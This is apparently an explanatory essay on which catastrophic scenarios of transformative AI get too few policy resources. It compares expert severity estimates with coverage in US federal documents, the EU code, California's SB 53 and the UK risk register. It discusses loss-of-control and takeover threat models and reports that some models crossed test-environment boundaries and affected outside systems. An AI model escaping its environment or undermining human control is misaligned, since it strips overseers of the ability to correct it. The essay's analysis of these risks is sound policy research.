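# Neglected Catastrophic Scenarios of Transformative AI and the Allocation of Policy Resources

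## Transformative AI, bad outcomes, and what it means to neglect one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not the system resembles a human mind. The term lets people discuss very large consequences without first agreeing on what machine intelligence is. Many of the possible consequences are good, but some are catastrophic, such as a pandemic engineered with AI help, a regime that nobody can remove, or AI systems that nobody can switch off. Governments and companies cannot prepare equally for every catastrophe, and most of their preparation goes to a few.

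Older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) describe a machine by comparing it with a person. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead defined transformative AI by its consequences, comparing them with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this definition and three others too loose to plan with, and divided transformative AI into levels. Every level involves what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and in extremity (how much they change).

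| Level | What changes | Historical parallel | A possible route through AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life, usually with a rise in productivity across the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Machines that people operate in ordinary language, automated decision-making |
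| Radically transformative | The same breadth, plus a radical shift in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most existing jobs, or much of science |

The labels can mislead because "transformative" is used for different levels of change. Karnofsky meant AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, which belongs in the bottom row, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the word without a modifier for something more like electricity. They also leave open whether the levels arrive in order. Nuclear weapons changed war but did not lead, at least directly, to broader change. Radical change might also come without a milder stage before it, in which case a government that waits for the milder stage as a warning will wait too long.

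As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are agents that plan, use software tools and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November survey from the World Internet Conference with Chinese and British co-leads, also describes systems that match or beat human scores on some expert tests and carry out multi-step cyberattacks on undefended practice networks.

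### The scenarios that get most discussion

A scenario is a described course of events leading to an outcome. Planners use scenarios to test how a policy would fare in each, not to predict which is likeliest. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gives a more formal method, in which planners pick the uncertain features of the world that matter most, set each to a value, and treat the combination as one scenario, usually with a story attached. For example, in one scenario AGI arrives in five years and making it safe turns out to be easy, while in another it arrives in twenty years and making it safe is very hard.

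Three scenarios get most of the discussion, and they serve as the yardstick for all the others.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers or society intend, seize control from humans. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, discusses the wider category of "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report gives three necessary conditions: the systems can undermine human control, they tend to use that ability, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible result, while others think the necessary abilities will never develop or that monitoring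 will catch the problem first.

Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for the severe versions. Since then, according to the World Internet Conference, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported models that crossed the boundaries of a test environment and affected real outside systems. In Anthropic's cases, the company had misconfigured the test environment. These incidents are far from a takeover, but they make the third condition look easier to meet than one might have hoped.

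The second scenario is an AI-assisted biological attack. AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build a weapon. It remains hard to judge how far the physical side of the work, such as obtaining materials, still stops people who have the instructions.

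Cyberattack, the third, has the most evidence from real use. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. But according to the World Internet Conference's survey, the models cannot yet complete a whole attack alone against a well-defended target.

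These three scenarios also have an official standing that most others lack. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models commit to assess four risks every time. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code's text, in *AI Act Documents*, mentions concentration of power and "non-human welfare" only in a long list of examples for companies to draw on when they look for further risks.

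### Severity, reversibility and speed

Bad outcomes differ in at least three ways, and it is easy to run them together.

Severity is the size of the harm. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) rates it on a three-step scale: systemic or national, global catastrophic, and existential. A "flash crash" in financial markets, which AI trading systems might cause by accident, would belong at the low end. Convergence Analysis cites it as a harm that would not directly threaten humanity's future. A pandemic that killed everyone would be existential.

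An extreme outcome is one at the far end of that scale, such as human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or suffering on a vast scale. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including a permanent dystopia. Most extreme outcomes that people discuss are also existential catastrophes. However, vast suffering that ended after a century and left humanity intact and free to recover would be extreme but not existential.

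Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm afterwards, and severity predicts it less well than one might expect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, as a harmless example of a change that is hard to reverse. It is probably not the best arrangement of keys, but so much now depends on it that it is very unlikely to change. Economists call this lock-in. AI surveillance that allowed an authoritarian government to suppress dissent permanently would be a much worse case. An existential catastrophe is both enormous and permanent.

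Speed is how quickly the harm unfolds once it has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older accounts of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and government. Both could end in the same place, but they call for different policies because speed determines how long anyone has to react. For harms that come fast and are hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's survey recommends tests before deployment and a way to shut the system down. For harms that accumulate slowly, it recommends long-term monitoring and early adjustment. The European code lists "high velocity" and "difficult or impossible to reverse" as separate characteristics of a risk.

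A slow harm leaves more time to respond but may never cause alarm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes one result, "trajectory neglect", in which people underestimate harms that build up over a history of use because safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. For example, checking a sample of a chatbot's answers and finding nothing unacceptable reveals little about how a year of daily conversation affects the user. The paper argues that low visibility is a poor reason to take a harm less seriously, which seems right. It does not rank slow harms above existential threats.

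### What counts as neglect

A neglected scenario is short of policy resources, which are the money, staff, legislative time, research effort and political attention that people can direct at a problem. All five are scarce. Legislative time is perhaps the least obvious of them. Some US federal measures on AI have taken more than a year to pass, in one case 664 days, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. It is also hard to convert one resource into another. A bill can mention a danger in a single sentence without providing money or staff, so a mention in law is weak evidence that anyone is working on the problem.

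Neglect can be absolute or relative. A scenario is neglected in the absolute sense if it gets few or no resources, however large or small the danger. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents on AI and found none that mentions the welfare or rights of AI systems. This is absolute neglect, but it does not by itself settle whether the subject deserves more resources, because many imaginable dangers are too trivial or absurd to get any.

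A scenario is relatively neglected if it gets fewer resources than its estimated probability and severity would suggest, compared with other scenarios. This is the more useful sense of neglect for policy, but it is harder to establish because it depends on those estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 11% for the centralisation of power, even assuming practical efforts at prevention. A legislature that took those numbers at face value and spent ten times as many hours on the first risk as on the second would be neglecting the second, even if it spent many hours on both. That choice could still be defensible, for instance if the legislature knew how to reduce the first risk but not the second.

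Neglect is also hard to measure because expert worry and government attention have no common unit. Hung and colleagues compare experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector of the economy is with the share of documents that mention the sector. They warn that the two quantities are not commensurable, and they use the result only to rank sectors. A gap between the two does not show how much regulation is missing.

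Neglect also depends on where one looks. Four arenas matter most: law and government, the companies that build AI, the funders who pay for work on it, and researchers. Loss of control shows how far they can diverge. Most leading AI developers test new models for abilities that could let a system escape human control, as Bengio and colleagues report, and a large research literature covers the subject. In the US federal documents, which run to January 20, 2026, the picture is nearly the reverse: 38 of the 684 mention AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, and 10 set out measures in any detail. So one of the most discussed scenarios in the field is crowded among companies and researchers and close to empty in American federal law on AI. (General laws that do not mention AI might still give some protection, and Hung and colleagues did not count those.)

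Attention to a scenario varies from place to place even within a single arena such as government, so a claim that "governments" neglect it, or don't, will usually be too coarse. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read speeches, press releases and national strategies from across Africa and concluded that governments there give close attention to the opportunities of AI and comparatively little to its safety. This emphasis is understandable, because many of those governments face pressing development problems and mostly buy advanced AI from abroad.

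Whether a topic counts as neglected also depends on the date. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the middle level of their table was neglected when they wrote, because discussion jumped from immediate harms to human-level machines. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were giving whole sections of their review to the labour market and human autonomy, so the claim is less true now, at least among researchers. A review can also leave topics out on purpose. The first edition of theirs, from 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The second omitted them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability and to complement the work of other bodies, including a United Nations panel. Anyone who counted topics in that review alone would mistake an intended division of labour for new neglect.

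People usually care about neglect because they take it as a sign that additional money or effort would achieve a lot, but that inference needs its own argument. The first questions are which routes to a very bad outcome are neglected, in which arena and at what date, and whether scenario analysis can reveal them or mostly repeats the dangers analysts already had in mind. Another is whether the most extreme outcomes should take priority when resources are too limited to address everything.

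## What laws, risk registers, company policies and budgets cover

Law is the easiest place to look for neglect, because researchers can count how many bills, orders and standards mention a danger and how many set out measures against it. Company policies and official risk registers also leave a written record, but it is harder to count, and budgets are the hardest to interpret.

### A map of about 1,000 documents

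CSET's AGORA archive collects laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) reported a pilot that sorted these documents by the dangers they address. The pilot covered more than 950 documents, according to CSET, and an update in April 2026 brought the total to more than 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

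The categories come from a separate MIT project. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 published lists and classifications, most of them by researchers, and sorted them into 24 categories in *The AI Risk Repository*. Checking a thousand legal documents by hand would take a very long time, so the mapping team used a language model. They had five models and six people classify the same six documents, then gave the rest to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done best.

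In the updated map, the documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, they least often cover AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. The first three of these also ranked lowest in the pilot, so that part of the ranking looks fairly stable.

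The initiative suggests that this pattern may reflect how mature each topic is, whether legal or technical tools exist to deal with it, and how closely it matches something regulators already do. The last explanation is probably important, because privacy and computer security had laws, agencies and specialists long before current AI systems. Legislators can borrow existing wording for those topics, but no comparable wording exists for collusion between two companies' AI systems.

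Most of the documents are American, federal and in English, so the map is less global than its size suggests. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the overwhelming majority as "hard law", meaning binding legal obligations, but the archive includes bills that never passed, so the label describes a document's form rather than whether it is legally binding.

### The 684 federal documents

Hung and colleagues narrowed the map to US federal documents whose last major step, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. That left 684 documents, each with a score from 1 to 3 on each of the 24 risks.

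A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means a brief mention, no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A score of 3 requires the document to set out measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph. A document has to address the risk itself to score above 1. For example, a bill that creates an oversight board does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

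Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3 on a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that score 3. For example, 21 documents mention power centralization and one of them treats it in detail, so its breadth is 21/684, or 3.1%, and its depth is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The table gives both measures for twelve of the risks. The last column, from Slattery and colleagues, shows how many of their 65 published lists include each risk.

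| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Breadth (share of 684) | Documents with detailed measures | Depth | Share of 65 published risk lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system security weaknesses | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% | 37% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% | 30% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% | 56% |
| Competitive dynamics (an unsafe race) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% | 21% |
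| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% | 25% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% | 48% |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 4.8% | 41% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% | 35% |
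| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | none | 3% |

The figure for weapons is uncertain because the published appendix switches two labels. It gives the label "fraud" to the description of cyberattacks and weapons, and the label "cyberattacks, weapon development" to the description of fraud. The two categories had swapped numbers between versions of the MIT list, which probably caused the mix-up. If the model scored documents by the description rather than the label, the true count for weapons is 160 documents, 62 of which cover the topic in detail. Federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks about three or four times as often as AI that pursues its own goals, depending on which count is right.

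As the first section noted, federal law covers AI takeover thinly. The 38 documents in its row may be an undercount, because the "dangerous capabilities" category also includes mass harm from misaligned systems. But even if no document appeared in both rows, the two together would come to 161, under a quarter of the total, and at most 50 documents would contain detailed measures against either risk. Many of those would concern people misusing AI.

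The power row also covers more than the scenario that matters here, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state. It combines concentration of power with unfair distribution of benefits, so some of the 21 documents may be about a few companies dominating a market. The number that deal with seizing a state could be much lower.

The last column helps distinguish risks that legislators neglect from risks that everyone neglects. The average published list of AI risks covers 8 of the 24 risks, while the average federal document covers about 4, so one would expect a given risk to appear about twice as often in the lists. Power centralization appears 13 times as often, and AI that pursues its own goals almost 9 times as often. People who write about AI risk are well aware of these two dangers, but federal law barely addresses them.

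Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are different, because few of the lists include them either. Only about three of the 65 lists mention multi-agent risks, but those lists cover them at length, with around 50 entries, or 3% of the total. AI welfare appears in about two lists.

These frequencies shift as the collection grows. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes nine additions in December 2025, including one that treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now lists more than 1,700 risks from 74 sources. The share of lists is a safer measure than the share of entries, since one very detailed list can add hundreds of entries.

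### Why law covers some dangers so thinly

Hung and colleagues give a few reasons for the gaps. Questions about how to distribute power and wealth are political, and those affected seldom agree on what counts as harm. Multi-agent risks are new and technical, and it is unclear who would be liable when several companies' agents cause damage together. In general, coverage is limited where harm is indirect or builds up slowly, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it.

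They also consider a more generous reading, in which legislators keep documents short on purpose so that agencies can adapt. A detailed rule written in 2022 might have required the wrong safeguard by 2026. The less generous reading is what they call symbolic governance, in which a document acknowledges a risk but goes no further. Some of the documents require an agency to draw up a roadmap for addressing security weaknesses but give no criteria for judging the result. We cannot tell from a text's length alone which reading is right in a given case.

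More than a third of the documents (251) mention competitive dynamics, the risk that a race will push developers or states to release unsafe systems. Only 41 of them set out detailed measures against it, the lowest share for any risk that appears in more than 40 documents.

### Limits of the counts

The classifier is the most obvious weakness. The MIT team warns that it tends to find coverage wherever a document uses the language of governance, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation study in spring 2026. Governance failure is probably the least reliable row because its score depends on a fine distinction between describing oversight and describing how it fails. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* has a separate note about that category. When few documents cover a risk, a single error can change the percentages substantially. If the model had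 scored one more of the nine multi-agent documents as detailed, depth would have doubled from 11% to 22%.

The 684 documents in the denominator also include some that had no reason to discuss risks such as AI takeover. One is a section of a flood-monitoring law about a hydrology fellowship, which names AI as a possible research priority. It counts as much as a major executive order because the study does not weight documents by importance. A breadth of 5.6% is therefore low partly because of such documents, and comparisons between risks are more informative than any single percentage.

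Proposals count equally with enacted law, which probably makes the federal government look more active than it is. The archive also leaves out classified documents, some of which might deal with the dangers the public ones omit.

AGORA also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it, so its counts can understate legal coverage as well as overstate it. Someone who used an AI system to release a pathogen, break into a power grid or overthrow a government would commit serious crimes under laws that never mention AI. Banks and hospitals also have extensive regulations of their own. A low count therefore does not show that no law covers a danger.

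But general institutions seem to help with some dangers more than others. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, which the first section cited for its severity scale, includes a pilot in which a small research team judged whether a competent government could respond to various AI crises without special preparation. The team judged that existing agencies could supply part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks, but mostly could not do so for loss of control or the concentration of power. It rated only 13 of 65 possible government capabilities, each at most twice, and describes the results as illustrative. Still, the finding makes sense, because public health agencies and cyber defence centres existed before advanced AI, while there is no long-established agency for shutting down a rogue model. If this is right, passing the missing general laws would narrow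 the gap for biological and cyber threats more than for takeover.

The federal corpus also stops in January 2026, and a count from then can go out of date within a year. Human control of AI has since risen on the political agenda, at least in Britain. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control and warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The government plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The document is a statement of intent from one government, and it might not score above a 2 on the scale that Hung and colleagues use.

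### Duties on the companies that build AI

A few documents matter most because they put direct duties on the developers of the most capable models. The European Union's code of practice commits signatories to always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They have to assess other risks only if they identify them as further risks.

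Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a state law that the federal count excludes, has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To qualify, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

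Loss of control is nearly absent from the federal documents, but it is one of the few dangers that trigger duties in both the EU and California. Harmful manipulation is on the European list but has no equivalent in the Californian definition. Neither text makes it compulsory to address the concentration of power.

The Californian definition requires a "single incident", which suits an explosion, an epidemic or a break-in. If people gradually lost their influence over the economy over twenty years, there might never be such an incident, in which case the definition would not apply however bad the final result was. A coup would fall under the definition only if it involved one of the three kinds of conduct and caused enough deaths or damage, so a bloodless coup might not qualify.

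Developers' policies have covered a similar set of dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied safeguards to three groups of abilities: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Companies revise these policies often, so the lists hold only for those dates.

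These policies work through thresholds. The company tests a model for a given ability, and if the model crosses the threshold, the company must add protections or hold the model back. A company can measure whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but it is much harder to test a single model for its effect on the balance of power between a government and its citizens, because that depends on who else has the model and what they do with it. This may explain part of the gap, although a company could still set rules about whom it sells to and what it will build for them.

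Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company has kept to its policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody outside has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Competition weakens the commitments further. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking measures that others can verify. This condition is understandable for a company that expects less careful rivals to overtake it, but it means the policy may protect people least during a race, when they would especially need it.

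In April 2026, Covi Franklin's *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments against 29 kinds of risk, from 0 if the instrument ignores the risk to 3 if it has both provisions and a means of enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for merely mentioning a risk. Because the average penalises narrow instruments for every risk outside their subject, the pattern of coverage is more useful. Economic and societal risks had almost no coverage, and the strongest coverage of dangers from the most advanced models came from companies' voluntary policies.

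California's law imposes binding duties to report, and New York's RAISE Act will add more from January 2027. Even such duties depend on a public body that can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage, and neither law specifies how the state will acquire those abilities.

### How the UK's risk assessment filters out extreme scenarios

Risk registers rank dangers against each other so that planners know what to prepare for, while a law can mention a danger without ranking it. Britain's register is especially useful to examine because the government publishes much of its method.

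The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment. The latest edition, UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on July 14. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score each from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then plot it on a grid.

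Under this method, officials now ask how likely an accident or natural hazard is within the next five years. They use two years for malicious acts, on the grounds that such threats change faster. Critics often say that the method excludes anything more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years, and *Capability-Based Planning* repeats the claim, citing work from 2018 and 2021. The two-year limit is now true only for malicious acts.

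The longer, five-year horizon followed years of criticism. A House of Lords committee examined the system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (UK Parliament, 2021). In the January 2023 debate on that report, one member said that planners had rarely thought beyond two years and that the system had "a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). Lord Clement-Jones interrupted the minister to complain that the government would not commit to looking beyond five years (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

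The split horizon means that officials could assess two AI scenarios over different periods, even though both depend on the same advances in AI. They could treat a takeover by misaligned systems that no human intended as an accident and consider the next five years, but they would consider only two years for a general using AI to seize control. Three extra years of AI progress could affect the estimate more than any other factor.

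The likelihood floor is probably less of an obstacle than it sounds. One chance in 100,000 per year is 0.001% a year, or about 0.005% over five years. The lowest band on the published 2026 scale covers everything below 0.2%, with no lower limit shown. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI this century. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, which is an artificial assumption, that is about 0.04% a year, or around 40 times the floor. Over five years it is about 0.2%, at the top of the lowest band. An official who accepted the forecast could not use the floor to leave AI out, but could still do so because of the horizon if they thought the risk lay mostly in the 2040s.

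The choice of scenario also filters out some catastrophes, though this is less noticed. For each risk, officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after they exclude "highly unlikely extremes". For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms and put the chance at 5 to 25% over five years. That scenario is sensible to plan for, but an engineered pandemic that killed most people would be an extreme version of the same risk, so the method would tend to exclude it before anyone scored it.

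The impact scale stops at 5, labelled "catastrophic". The UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the scale is logarithmic, so each step represents a large increase in harm. A new pandemic and a nationwide power cut both score 5, and human extinction would have to score 5 too. An extreme scenario that did get onto the grid would therefore rank below the power cut overall if officials thought it unlikely.

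AI itself is mostly outside the grid. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government removed chronic risks from the security assessment in 2022. UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), published in July, now covers 26 of them. Officials in charge of the sudden risks must still explain how AI could make each one worse. The guide's example is cyberattack, which AI can automate and make easier for less skilled attackers.

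This arrangement works reasonably well where AI makes other risks worse. It would also suit gradual disempowerment, which closely fits the definition of a chronic risk. It works badly for a sudden loss of control, in which AI would be the emergency itself. *Capability-Based Planning* argues that the UK's only remaining way to prepare for such an emergency is a separate exercise that tests the government's 23 response capabilities. As of summer 2026, the government had not named a body to work out what an AI crisis would require across departments.

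A good defence of the British register is that it is meant to give planners a representative set of dangers, not a full list, so that they can prepare for consequences that many dangers share, such as loss of power or a surge of patients. A hospital generator works whether a storm or an AI system caused the blackout. But the same pilot study found that its most severe scenarios called for the ability to contain AI models and the computers they run on. Storms do not call for that ability, so preparing for common consequences would not also produce it.

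Listing a risk on the British register does not guarantee adequate preparation for it. Influenza was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The Lords committee heard that other countries had regarded the British system as a model before COVID-19 caught the country unprepared.

### Budgets

None of these counts measures spending. The MIT and Georgetown map records which risks, sectors and stages of development a document covers. A danger could therefore be well funded even if few laws mention it, or have no budget even if many do.

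Total spending on "AI safety" is a poor guide to spending on each scenario, because funders usually give money to institutions, not scenarios. The UK government set up the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. The institute studies biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control, among other things, and the total does not show how much went to each. Philanthropic grants are also hard to divide by scenario. Research on what happens inside a language model might help to prevent an AI takeover, expose a model's hidden loyalty to one politician, or find out whether the model has experiences that matter morally, so a grant for it could be counted entirely under any of the three.

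Finding out how much is spent on each danger would require reading grants and programme budgets one at a time and deciding how to divide up work that addresses several dangers, much as the MIT team did for laws. Without this breakdown, total spending on AI safety is weak evidence of how much goes to any particular scenario. The total can rise quickly while spending on AI-enabled coups, or on conflict between AI systems, stays close to zero.

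## Which risks experts judge most severe, compared with policy coverage

Whether a risk with thin legal coverage is relatively neglected depends on how likely and severe it is. Nobody has data on past catastrophes from transformative AI, so researchers have mostly asked experts to judge both.

### The 2020 survey of existential scenarios

In August 2020, a small team sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field. Seventy-five replied. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

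- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems, which developers have accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
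- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

A sixth option covered "other scenarios".

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios." Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

The survey is fairly good evidence that researchers were neglecting some scenarios as of 2020. The scenario with a single hostile system had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents' median estimate of its likelihood was about the same. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for that scenario, perhaps because they now expected other scenarios to happen first.

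But the 20% is a total for all the unnamed scenarios, so it does not show that any one of them was likelier than a named one. If "other" contained ten scenarios, they would average about 2% each. Respondents also had to assume that a catastrophe would occur when they gave these percentages. Someone who put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%, and gave "other" a 20% share, would put the combined chance of those other scenarios at 1%.

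Respondents also disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random. The survey did not cover laws, budgets, or non-existential catastrophes.

### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the source of two estimates in the first section, is a more recent survey that covers a much wider range of harm. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and, between rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

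The experts rated the same 24 risks that the MIT team used to sort laws, but each rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

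They did this under two conditions. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate was still at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

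Experts expected mitigation to reduce the risk from power centralization less than most of the other severe risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%, while the estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert attributed this to the companies developing AI often being the best placed to capture its benefits, which reinforces their position. That seems plausible, but the size of these reductions is hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. A large drop could also mean that people are already working on the risk, or that the initial estimate was higher.

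The percentages total more than 100% and cannot meaningfully be added together. The categories overlap and the underlying events may interact, as the researchers warned in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). For example, a pandemic that someone engineered with a hastily released model could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

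### How the severity score works

The study ranks risks by a severity score from 1 to 5, which is a weighted average of the five levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives a worked example. If experts assign 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic, the score is

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

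This score is a poor guide to extreme outcomes because every step on the scale counts equally. A risk certain to cause substantial harm (defined as up to 99 deaths) would score 3, and so would a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Most people who care about catastrophes would not consider these risks equally serious.

The top five scores are nearly tied, between 3.44 and 3.49. The chance of catastrophe separates the risks better. For example, false information has the fifth-highest score and a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, the category closest to AI takeover, scores outside the top five, but experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%.

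### Severity and federal coverage side by side

Hung and colleagues counted federal documents for the same 24 risks. The table compares their counts with the severity scores for the five risks that scored highest.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Same, with pragmatic mitigations | Share of 684 federal documents that mention it | Rank among 24 risks by number of documents |
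| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 18.0% | 9th |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 36.7% | 4th |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 16.4% | 10th |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 3.1% | 21st |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 13.3% | 11th |

Four of the five risks are in the top half for policy coverage. The fifth, power centralization, ranks 21st, ahead of only the devaluation of human effort, multi-agent risks and AI welfare. The gap is even larger in detailed coverage. Between 25 and 48 documents set out specific measures against each of the other four risks, but only one does so for power centralization.

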